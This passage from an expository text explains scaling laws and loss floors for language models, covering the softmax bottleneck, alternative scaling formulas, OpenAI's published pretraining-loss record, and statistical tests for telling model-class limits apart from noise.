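The law still predicts slow improvement for the small models, but in 2024 Nathan Godey and others reported that the performance of some of them fell late in training and then flattened out. A narrow model class explains why performance would stop improving but not, by itself, why it would fall. One possible reason is that LAMBADA's passages come from novels, while Pythia's training text came from many kinds of sources, so getting better at the mix might have made a small model worse at novels. Godey and colleagues proposed a more specific cause, the *softmax bottleneck*.

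A language model condenses the text so far into a list of d numbers, h, where d is the model's *width*. Each token i in the vocabulary has its own list of d numbers, wᵢ, and the token's score is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. In 2017, Zhilin Yang and others pointed out that this limits the log probabilities a model can produce. If they are arranged in a table with a row for every context and a column for every token, every row is a weighted sum of the same d + 1 rows. The rows of the true table may vary in far more ways. The smallest Pythia model, for example, has a width of 512, so all its rows are weighted sums of the same 513, though its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens.

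The restriction is easy to see in a model with a width of 1 and three tokens. Each token has a single number, and the context multiplies all three numbers by h. If h is positive, the token with the largest number is the most probable, and if h is negative, the one with the smallest number is. The token with the middle number can never be the most probable. Suppose three contexts are equally common and each is always followed by a different token, so the noise floor is zero. At best, the model gets two contexts right and gives the correct token in the third a probability just below one half. Its average loss therefore cannot fall below (ln 2)/3, or about 0.23 nats, however much text it trains on.

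A width of 2 removes this particular error. In two dimensions, any number of tokens can be arranged around a circle so that each is the most probable in some context. But two tokens on opposite sides of the circle cannot both have a probability near one half while the rest stay near zero. The bottleneck therefore matters most where several unrelated words could plausibly come next, which happens often in ordinary text.

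Godey and colleagues found signs of this problem mainly in models with a width below about 1,000. In the Pythia family, narrow models are also shallow and have few parameters, so that observation alone could not isolate the effect of width. They therefore fitted narrower output layers to larger models that were already trained, and predictions got noticeably worse when the output layer had fewer than about 1,000 dimensions. This is decent evidence that the restriction makes predictions worse, but weaker evidence that it caused the late decline, because the best narrow model should still be reachable at the end of training. The restriction also cannot be the only source of approximation error, since models much wider than 1,000 keep improving as they grow.

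A decline is not inevitable either. The smallest Pythia model was trained on about 4,300 tokens per parameter. In a study first released at the end of 2023, Nikhil Sardana and others trained 47 models, some on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and found that quality kept improving. This is consistent with the fitted law, in which the gains shrink but never quite stop, and suggests that something in the Pythia training procedure contributed to the decline.

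More recent evidence on width comes from an artificial problem. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to copy a teacher that multiplies each of 1,024 input features by a fixed number. The copying network must pass the features through a narrower layer of K numbers, so they interfere with one another. The training examples are noise-free and unlimited, so neither noise nor a shortage of data can set a floor on the loss. The final loss depended on K, however long training ran. Part of this limit arises because the projection into the narrow layer is random and fixed, whereas a real language model would learn it.

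In this experiment, the speed of learning did not show that the loss would reach a floor. In one setting, theory predicted that a full-width network's loss would fall as a power law in training time with exponent 0.09. The narrow networks' loss fell much faster through the middle of training, roughly in proportion to 1/time, and then levelled off. Extrapolating from the middle of training would therefore have wrongly favoured the narrow networks. The experiment concerns how features share a hidden layer and has no softmax, so it supports the general idea that width can limit a model but does not test the explanation of the Pythia curves.

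### Other shapes for the same curve

The Chinchilla law has some odd properties outside the range it came from. With the corrected constants, a billion-parameter model that has read 1,000 tokens should have a loss of about 169 nats. Guessing uniformly among 32,000 tokens gives 10.4. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a law that stays within sensible bounds:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ.

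L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. D now counts only unique examples, and T counts all examples seen in training, including repeats. The three terms of h represent too little capacity, too little training, and overfitting. When h is small, as it is for a well-trained language model, L is roughly E + (L₀ − E)h, which is again a sum of separate terms.

Separating D from T makes the phrase "more data" more precise. Collecting new examples without increasing the number of training steps shrinks only the overfitting term, while going over the old examples more often shrinks only the undertraining term. When D and T both grow without limit, only the capacity term a/N^α remains, so for a fixed N the law has a floor in the same place as the Chinchilla law, and for the same reason.

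This scaling law differs from the Chinchilla law when the data are fixed and the model grows. As the number of parameters N increases, the capacity term falls but the overfitting term rises, so there is a best model size, which grows as a power of the number of unique examples. In an experiment with 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best size was around 250,000 parameters, and a larger network did worse even at its best point in training.

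Bryant and Liu tested the law on four sets of their own experiments and five published sets of language-model runs. Each time, they fitted it to the runs that used less compute or the smaller datasets and predicted the rest. It had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests, and in those it beat the best of five other formulas by a median factor of 1.5. The Chinchilla law's predictions were off by only about 2 per cent on the held-out losses of its own original grid, but its errors were much larger with repeated data, a factor of about 1.4 on the handwritten digits. Bryant and Liu fit the lowest loss reached at any point in a run, so their formula would not reflect any worsening late in training, a limitation that matters for the Pythia curves.

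Two other theories from 2026 replace the sum with a maximum. In Majumdar's law, the loss above E is the larger of A/N^a and B/D^b, apart from lower-order corrections. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) derive a similar law in *Effective Frontiers*, with a third term in the maximum for too little training. They assume that a task consists of countless separate patterns, some common and most rare, and that a language model learns the common ones first. Limited capacity and limited data each stop the model at some point in this order. Both limits therefore leave out largely the same rare patterns, so the losses they cause overlap instead of adding up.

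If only the data grow, such a law predicts a steady fall and then a sudden stop. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, A/N^a and B/D^b are equal for a billion-parameter model at about 20 billion tokens. Beyond that point, the law with a maximum promises nothing from more text, and the law with a sum still promises 0.36 nats. (A fit of the new law to the same runs would give somewhat different constants.)

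The sudden stop is hard to believe if taken literally. The law implies that at any given N and D, only one of the two is worth increasing. Yet the models with thousands of tokens per parameter were still improving with more text, when more parameters would certainly have helped too. The law is more defensible as a statement about orders of magnitude, because the sum of two positive terms is never more than twice the larger one. The two laws can therefore have the same exponents but predict different gains from the next tenfold increase in data, which is what someone planning a training run wants to know.

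The picture of patterns also allows the loss to level off gradually. Suppose the frequency of the k-th pattern is proportional to k^(−1.5), and a model has room for the first K patterns and learns each one the first time it appears. Once the training set is large enough to contain the K-th pattern once on average, the expected excess loss is about 9 per cent above its floor. With ten times as much data, it is indistinguishable from the floor. The loss therefore levels off over roughly one tenfold increase in data, much faster than in the Chinchilla law, where a tenfold increase removes only about half of the remaining gap. Real patterns probably have to appear more than once to be learned, and noise would slow the approach to the floor further.

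### When the model grows with the data

Developers can increase the number of parameters, N, as they add training data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that they should increase parameters and tokens in about equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The table uses the corrected constants to compare this policy with keeping the model at a billion parameters.

| Training tokens | Loss with 1 billion parameters | Loss with one parameter per 20 tokens |
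|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 200 billion | 2.33 | 2.13 |
| 2 trillion | 2.24 | 1.96 |
| 20 trillion | 2.20 | 1.88 |
| no limit | 2.17 | 1.82 |

The comparison is a little unfair, because the computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. From the first row to the fourth, that computation grows a thousandfold in the middle column and a millionfold in the last. Developers also have a good reason to choose a smaller model, since it takes less computation to run once it is trained.

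"Mis-specified" describes the middle column well, because the class stays fixed. It is also true of every row in the last column, since no network with a finite number of parameters matches the distribution of human text exactly. But there it obscures the fact that the approximation error shrinks towards zero as the classes grow, as in the sieves of statistical theory. At any moment the developer has limited capacity, which money can extend. It seems better to keep "mis-specified" for a shortfall that remains under the planned way of spending more, and to call any other shortfall capacity-limited.

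In this sense, a growing network can still be mis-specified if there is something that no network in the family can represent at any size. The constant E would include any resulting loss without showing it separately.

### What the constant E contains

Many authors treat E as the entropy of text, the uncertainty about the next token that would remain even for a perfect predictor. Zou and colleagues define it that way. Majumdar equates E with the conditional entropy of the output given the input. He argues that it sets an upper limit on reliability, which extra context can raise but scaling cannot.

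A fitted E need not equal this quantity. Suppose every model in an experiment sees only the previous 2,048 tokens, and seeing the earlier text in a long document would lower the loss by 0.1 nats on average. Every measured loss then includes this 0.1, and the fit adds it to E because it is the same for all N and D. The same is true of any weakness in the architecture or training method that all the models share and that does not shrink with N or D. Whether the 0.1 counts as noise or approximation error depends on which inputs count as available, as with the unrecorded variable in the parabola problem.

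The fit would also count a very slow improvement as part of the constant E. For example, a component of the loss that is 0.2 nats for the smallest model in Hoffmann's grid and shrinks by 2.3 per cent with every tenfold increase in parameters would change by about 0.01 nats across the whole grid. Nearly all of it would be included in E, although it approaches zero as the number of parameters grows without limit.

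Even without such complications, E is hard to estimate, because it is the loss in the limit of infinite model size and data. The original and corrected values differ by 0.13 nats, although they come from largely the same training runs. Under the corrected law, a billion-parameter model already trained on a trillion tokens would lower its loss by less than that if given unlimited further text. Zhao and Ren note that the estimate of E is tied to those of the slope and the amplitude, so an error in one shifts the others.

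Majumdar also looks for ceilings in test scores. On most writing tests, the best models get nearly the same score, well below full marks. On mathematics tests where the best models score nearly the same, the top scores are close to perfect. Majumdar takes the writing results as a sign that good writing depends on tastes that no prompt can specify. That may be right, but as with the four methods on the Diabetes130 data, similar scores could also come from a weakness that all the models share.

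### OpenAI's record of pretraining losses

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, published the losses of the company's language models since GPT-3.5, which came out in 2022. These are *pretraining* losses, measured before developers use reinforcement learning to turn a text predictor into an assistant. They were measured on text from OpenAI's own computer code. Pachocki wanted AI developers to agree on limits based on this measure, but the figures are also a rare record of how the loss changed over several generations of commercial models.

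*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. According to the fitted lines, it fell more in the nine months from February to November 2026 than in the previous three years.

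Under a scaling law with fixed constants, yearly gains should instead get smaller. If a developer always divides its computation well between parameters and tokens, the part of the loss above E falls as a power of the computation. Multiplying the computation by the same factor every year then removes the same share of whatever is left of that part. If the earlier decline had come from doubling the computation each year, a decline seven times as fast would require multiplying it by at least 2⁷, or 128, each year.

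The flat stretch is just as instructive. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and then a huge drop to GPT-6.2. Anyone who had estimated the floor at the end of 2025 from these losses alone would probably have put it close to the latest value, and the 2026 models would have gone straight through it. (The assistants themselves did improve during those three years, almost entirely, in Mowshowitz's view, because of the later stages of training.)

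OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, and Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. The new tokens are longer on average, which raises the loss per token on the same text. Without a correction, the change would hide some progress in the flat stretch, but it would not by itself produce the later fall.

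If the fall is real, its most likely cause is that OpenAI changed how it built its models. In a forum post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its models since March 2026 combine the research accumulated over those years with computing power that was already available. gw offers this as the default explanation, without claiming to know that it is true. If it is, the Chinchilla law would still describe models built by one method, because a scaling law's constants depend on the architecture, training procedure and text used in the runs it was fitted to. Bryant and Liu say this of their own law, and Zhao and Ren add that a new training procedure can change the floor as well as the slope.

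The record cannot show what additional data alone achieved, because size, text, computation and method all changed from one model to the next. The same is true of the loss curve that Anthropic released in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for example in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Such a forecast requires using the same method in the small runs and the large one. Neither company's curve shows how much further loss can fall. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki himself lists an "unknown floor" among the measure's problems.

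A smaller experiment separated some of the causes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a typical public training method and a typical public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. Because the text differed, they could not compare losses, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At the largest scale they tried, the newer text helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computation, and the newer methods helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

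Most of that 12-fold gain did not come from more text of the same kind, which is what D measures in a scaling law. The newer collections were larger, but their makers had also filtered them much more carefully. Patel and Han suspect that filtering helps small models most, because poor text takes up their limited capacity, and that very large models might do better with more text of lower average quality. The best model in a narrow class depends on the inputs it is used on, as the straight line fitted to different parts of a parabola showed, and a developer who cannot enlarge the class may still be able to choose the inputs.

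## Telling a model-class floor from noise

When a learning curve goes flat, the remedy depends on the cause. A richer model class would help if the error has reached the limit of the current class, but only better inputs help if it has reached the noise floor. Training may also have stopped too early, or the curve may be on a temporary plateau that would end with more data. The curve alone is not enough to distinguish these causes, but several tests can each rule out some of them.

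### Two problems with one learning curve

Suppose a dataset has 100 inputs, all independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and an analyst fits a linear regression on only the first 20. In a noise-limited problem, the other 80 inputs have no effect and the noise variance is 1. In a class-limited problem, the other 80 together add 0.9 to the outcome's variance, and the noise variance is 0.1.

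For p fitted inputs, omitted signal of variance m and noise variance σ², Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, prove that the expected squared error is exactly

(m + σ²) × (1 + p/(n − p − 1))

when n is at least p + 2. Since m + σ² equals 1 in both problems, the two learning curves are identical. A regression on all 100 inputs gives very different results in the two cases.

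| Training examples | 20 inputs, either problem | 100 inputs, noise-limited | 100 inputs, class-limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 1.24 | 26.0 | 2.60 |
| 200 | 1.11 | 2.01 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

As in the earlier model of omitted inputs, we cannot distinguish the two problems using only the first 20 inputs and the outcome. We can distinguish them by fitting the richer class to enough data. With 105 examples, the larger regression does worse than the smaller one even in the problem where it eventually reduces the error by 90 per cent.

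The analyst could instead measure the outcome a second time for 20 of the cases. Half the average squared difference between the two measurements estimates the noise variance, with a standard error of about a third of its value. The estimate would be around 1.0 in the noise-limited problem and around 0.1 in the class-limited one, so 20 extra measurements would probably be enough to tell the two problems apart.

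### Training error and test error

A model that minimises training error is tuned to its training examples, so its training error is, on average, no higher than the expected error of the best-in-class model, and its test error is no lower. With 200 examples, the regression on 20 inputs has an average training error of 0.90 and a test error of 1.11, on either side of the best-in-class error of 1.00. If the gap between training and test error is small, more data of the same kind would improve this class's test error only slightly. The gap doesn't show whether the floor comes from noise or from the model class, because the training and test errors are the same in both problems.

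The reasoning also assumes that training has found the minimum. If it stopped early, both errors can be high and close together, as if the class had reached its limit. Training for longer, or from several random starting points, can check for this. If either lowers the training error, at least part of the apparent floor is optimisation error.

A wide gap between training and test error is harder to interpret. In the solved example with inputs of +1 and −1, the matched Gaussian process and the linear fit both had test errors of about 0.3 after 500 examples. The linear fit had a training error of roughly 0.2, while the Gaussian process passed almost exactly through the training outcomes. Only the Gaussian process's plateau was temporary. But a flexible model can also pass through outcomes that are pure noise, so a wide gap shows only that the class might do better with more data.

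### A richer class on the same data

Noise cannot explain a floor if a richer model class beats it on the same inputs and test cases, as in the comparison of object detectors. Failure to beat the floor is weaker evidence that noise sets it, because the richer class may have too little data, like the regression with 105 examples.

Comparing two models on the same cases also makes small improvements visible. *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) splits the expected Brier score of a risk model into two parts. The first is the noise floor, which is the average of r(1 − r), where r is a patient's true risk given the inputs. The second is the average squared distance between the predicted risk and r. The noise floor is the same for every model, so it cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's.

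In the heart-patient simulations, for example, a misfit of 2.35 percentage points for every patient would add only about 0.00055 to the Brier score. With 1,700 test patients, a single score has a standard error of about 0.005, nine times the effect. But the difference between this model's score and a correct model's score on the same patients has a standard error of about 0.0003. In practice, the comparison model would have errors of its own, so the difference would usually understate how far the first model is from the truth.

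### Residuals and specification tests

A quicker check is to plot the residuals, the differences between outcomes and predictions, against each input. The residuals form a clear U when a straight line is fitted to a parabola. Inputs that the model doesn't use are worth including. In the class-limited problem, if the 80 unused inputs matter equally, each has a correlation of about 0.1 with the residuals. A typical significance test on one input then needs roughly 700 examples to detect this correlation four times out of five.

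James Ramsey's RESET test automates part of this for regression. Yu's *Specification and Data Issues* explains that the analyst adds the square, and perhaps the cube, of the fitted values to the regression and tests whether their coefficients are zero. If the coefficients appear to be nonzero, the model may be missing curves or interactions. With 20 inputs, though, the squared fitted value combines 210 squares and products into one term, so the test can easily miss a single omitted interaction. For yes-or-no outcomes, Ramalho found in simulations that adding one or two powers works best, and that RESET often detects a given fault almost as well as a test designed for it.

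RESET is mostly not a test for omitted variables, despite its reputation as one. *RESET* (2022) simulates wages for 1,000 people and fits a model that leaves out a variable that affects wages. The test gives a p-value of 0.94, which is no evidence of misspecification. The missing variable's average effect is linear in education, the model's only input, so a straight line in education is the right shape. By the definitions used here, the model is correctly specified for its input, and the missing variable only raises the noise floor.

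The two matrices in the sandwich covariance, K and V, are equal when the model is correct. According to *New Directions in Information Matrix Testing* (Golden, Henley and colleagues, 2013), White proposed in 1982 to detect mis-specification by testing for this equality. In the clinic example, where an analyst fitted an exponential distribution to waits spread evenly over 20 minutes, K is a third of V, so the test would detect the error with enough data. But suppose that half the patients are seen immediately and the other half wait exactly 20 minutes. The mean and standard deviation of the waits are then both 10 minutes, as they are for the fitted exponential, so K equals V and the test would miss the error, even though the model is badly wrong.

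The test also needs a reasonably large sample, and one common early version performed poorly even with large samples. In *Generalized information matrix tests for detecting model misspecification*, Golden, Henley and colleagues (2016) derived several newer versions for logistic regression, all of which performed well at the larger sample sizes they tried.

A rejection from either test does not show how much prediction suffers. White's test can reject a model because its noise assumption is wrong, even if the model predicts the average outcome perfectly. With enough data, even a trivial flaw becomes statistically significant. *Misspecification in Statistical Models* recommends measuring the size of the misspecification with an index by Bruce Lindsay and Liawei Liu, which is essentially the number of examples needed to detect that the model is false. A model that takes a million examples to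 refute is probably good enough for most uses, though a rare error can still matter if its consequences are serious.

### Measuring the noise with repeats

Repeated observations of the same inputs give an estimate of the noise floor without fitting any model. Economists use such estimates to measure a model's *completeness*, which *Theory as data compression* (2026) defines as the share of the possible reduction in prediction error that the model achieves. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) estimated the lowest possible error with a lookup table that predicts the average outcome for each distinct set of inputs.

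In one dataset, 179 students stated the guaranteed amount of money they valued as much as each of 50 lotteries. In another, people made up sequences of eight coin flips, and the task was to predict the last flip from the first seven.

| | Lotteries | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 103.81 | 0.2500 |
| Best existing theory | 67.38 | 0.2492 |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 0.2441 |
| Completeness of the theory | 95% | 14% |

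Both theories have errors only 2 to 3 per cent above the lookup table's, but the lottery theory captures nearly everything predictable, while the coin-flip theory captures very little. A flat curve at 0.2492 would look like pure chance to someone without the lookup table.

The table needs many examples for each set of inputs. Even about 164 for each of the 128 possible starts of a coin-flip sequence left some estimation error. The table's error was 0.2592 with a tenth of the data and 0.2458 with half. The gap between its error and a floor of about 0.2424 shrinks almost exactly in inverse proportion to the amount of data. If that floor is right, the theory is only about 10 per cent complete.

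The noise estimate also depends on what counts as a repeat. The lottery table treats differences between students as noise. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted students into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries, the lookup error on a subset of the data was only 55.45. In the class-limited problem, comparing different cases that share the first 20 inputs would give a noise variance of 1.0, but measuring the same case twice gives 0.1. That 0.1 would hold even if the other 80 inputs were unrecorded, because they do not change between the two measurements. Low noise between repeated measurements of the same case, with no gain from richer models, therefore suggests a missing input.

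*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a broken bone needs a cast. If the model gives a large group of scans a probability of 50 per cent, every scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and the rest clearly not, with the model unable to tell which. With one label per scan, the data look the same in both cases. If two doctors label each scan independently, they disagree on about half the scans in the first case and on none in the second. For yes-or-no labels like these, half the rate of disagreement estimates the noise part of the Brier score, which is the average of r(1 − r), where r is the probability that a doctor says a given scan needs a cast.

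The doctors' errors must be independent, since two doctors with the same training may give the same wrong answer. And as Ahdritz and colleagues note, a health outcome happens only once per patient, so nobody can repeat it.

Measuring how much several trained networks disagree is no substitute for repeats. Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks on a synthetic function that had rapid swings and almost no noise in one region. The networks missed the swings in much the same way, so they agreed with one another, and the method counted their shared error as noise in the data.

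### Extrapolating to the asymptote

One can also fit a formula to the measured learning curve and read off its limit. Viering and Loog recommend formulas that allow a nonzero limit, and advise trying several. They also warn that one can overfit a learning curve, so it is best to fit the formula to the smaller training sizes and check it on the larger ones. The analyst should retune the model's settings at every size, because settings that suit 500 examples may limit the performance of a model trained on 50,000.

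Even when a formula fits the data well, its floor can be very uncertain. Suppose a classifier's error rate is 15.0 per cent with 400 examples, 13.5 with 800 and 12.5 with 1,600. The formula 10 + 100/√n, in percentage points, has a floor of 10 per cent and fits these figures to within rounding. A power law with no floor, fitted through the first and last points, gives 13.7 at 800. On a test set of 10,000 cases, the standard error of each measurement is about 0.3 points, so the measurements barely distinguish the two formulas. At a million examples, however, the first predicts an error rate of 10.1 per cent and the second 5.4. The constant E in the language-model scaling laws is uncertain for the same reason.

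Even if we knew exactly what error the current model would approach with unlimited data, we couldn't tell how much of it came from noise and how much from approximation error. Extrapolating the learning curve therefore helps mainly with deciding whether more data is worth collecting for that model.

### When data cannot show that a model is near its best

For a class that cannot fit the training data perfectly, the training error gives a lower limit on the best-in-class error. Müller, Luo and Barber (2025), in *Are all models wrong?*, investigate when such a limit is possible without any assumptions about the distribution of the data. Given a fixed model class and n independent examples, a valid method must produce a number at or below the best-in-class error with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the distribution. This is harder than finding an upper limit, which the test error of any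 single member can provide, because a lower limit has to hold for every member at once.

A lower limit on the best error rate a model class can achieve would help an analyst choose between more data and a richer class. Suppose the lowest training error rate any model in the class can achieve on 10,000 examples is 10 per cent. One formula for the limit then gives about 9.2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If the fitted model has a true error rate of 11 per cent, more data could remove at most about 2 points, and any larger improvement would need a different class or better inputs. If the best error rate in the class were known to be 3 per cent, collecting more data for the same class would make sense.

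The main theorem limits what any valid method can achieve. For every N of at least n, the probability that its lower limit exceeds the class's lowest training error on N examples is at most

α + n²/(2N).

If the class can fit N examples perfectly, the training error in the formula is zero, so the formula bounds the chance of getting any positive limit. With n = 1,000, α = 0.05 and a class that can fit 10 million examples, the chance is at most 10 per cent. A valid but useless method can reach half that chance by ignoring the data and reporting an enormous limit 5 per cent of the time.

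The proof replaces the real distribution with a finite set of N examples, from which n are drawn with replacement. The class fits all N perfectly, so its best error on this set is zero, and a valid method may give a positive lower bound on that error with probability at most α. But the n draws look like an ordinary sample unless some example is drawn twice, which happens with probability at most n²/(2N). On real data, the method therefore gives a positive lower bound with probability at most α + n²/(2N), even if the real best-in-class error is large.

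This leaves classes that can fit the n training examples but cannot fit many more than n² examples. For some of these classes, a positive limit is possible. For instance, if a function takes only a limited number of distinct values, it will probably make the same prediction for two training examples, and if their outcomes differ, that reveals an error. Müller and colleagues show that a positive limit is generally impossible for linear models with many more inputs than examples. With a million training examples, n² is 10¹², so the theorem does not determine whether a positive limit is possible for most neural networks.

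Repeated inputs help here too, because no function can match two different outcomes at the same input. Kumar and Kargaran (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Risk Certificates for Representation-Based Prediction*, extend this idea to inputs that are close but not identical by considering only functions with a limited slope. If the slope is at most 2 and two inputs are 0.1 apart, the predictions can differ by at most 0.2. If the outcomes differ by 1.0, the two squared errors must add up to at least 0.32. Under mild conditions, combining many such constraints gives a lower limit on error that approaches the best-in-class error as the groups of examples grow. They point out that the limit still doesn't show whether the error comes from noise, lost information or the restriction on slope.

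They also show how easily a model class can be wrongly blamed for poor accuracy. On a bike-rental dataset, they compared 54 model classes, each with an accuracy target. Every class contained a function that met its target on the evaluated data, but in 39 classes both fitted models missed it. Rejecting those classes because of the fitted models would have been premature. But the evidence for keeping them is also limited, because the calculation used the evaluated outcomes to show that a good function exists, and that function might do worse on new data.

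### Stopping when predictions are stable

Medical researchers can use a learning curve while a study is still recruiting. Legha, Ensor and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Sequential sample size calculations and learning curves safeguard the robust development*, using records of 20,413 intensive-care patients, 17.3 per cent of whom developed acute kidney injury. They added patients in groups of 100 and refitted a six-input logistic regression each time. They also refitted it to 200 random resamples of the patients so far to see how much the predictions changed.

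The usual formula had suggested 342 patients, assuming a c-statistic of 0.78. The actual c-statistic was 0.67, and the calibration slope, corrected for overfitting, did not reach the target of 0.9 until 1,100 patients had been included. Stable risk predictions for each patient required more patients still. The average width of the 95 per cent uncertainty interval fell to 10 percentage points at 1,500 patients, and a related criterion for the largest likely error was met at 1,800.

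These rules protect well against optimistic planning, but they measure only estimation error, because every resampled model comes from the same class and the calculations treat the risks predicted by the model fitted to all current patients as the true risks. Legha and colleagues assumed straight-line effects for simplicity and note that one could investigate curved ones.

For example, suppose that risk depends only on potassium. A quarter of patients have low potassium and a quarter have high potassium, both with a 30 per cent risk, and the rest have normal potassium and a 5 per cent risk. A straight-line model's predictions will converge to 17.5 per cent for everyone. The model would meet both rules on individual stability with about 500 patients, according to a large-sample calculation, although every prediction would be wrong by about 12.5 percentage points. If doctors treat anyone whose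 predicted risk is at least 10 per cent, they will treat all the patients with normal potassium unnecessarily. The reported probability of misclassification would be close to zero, because the resampled models would all make the same mistake.

None of the stopping measures would reveal this. The *expected value of perfect information* estimates how much better decisions would be with the true risks, but it takes those risks from the same kind of model. A low c-statistic is a hint, though noise or missing inputs could explain it equally well. An ordinary calibration check would miss the problem, as it did in the heart-patient simulations. Comparing predicted and observed risks within each potassium group would expose it. So would running a second model with curved effects and comparing the two models' Brier scores or c-statistics on patients held out from both.

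### An order for the tests

A practitioner with a flat learning curve could start with the checks that need no new data:

1. Train for longer, try several random starts and retune the settings at each training size. This costs computing time and can reveal poor optimisation.
2. Compare training and test error, which costs nothing extra. If the gap is small and training has converged, more data will do little for the current class.
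3. Plot the residuals against every recorded input, used or unused, and run RESET or a similar test. This takes perhaps an hour for a small dataset, and a clear pattern suggests what to add to the model.
4. Fit one or two richer classes and compare them with the current model on the same test cases. This can take days of work and needs a test set large enough to detect a useful difference.
5. Repeat the measurement for a few dozen cases, if the outcome allows it. The cost ranges from a few minutes of a second doctor's time to a new laboratory experiment.
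6. Extrapolate the learning curve and collect a moderate amount of new data to check the forecast before paying for a large amount. This is usually the most expensive step, and the only direct way to find out whether a plateau is temporary.

Where repeated measurements are easy to get, as with image labels, researchers can collect them before trying richer models to see how much a better model could gain. Outcomes such as death can't be repeated, so the error of the best model found so far gives only an upper limit on the noise floor.
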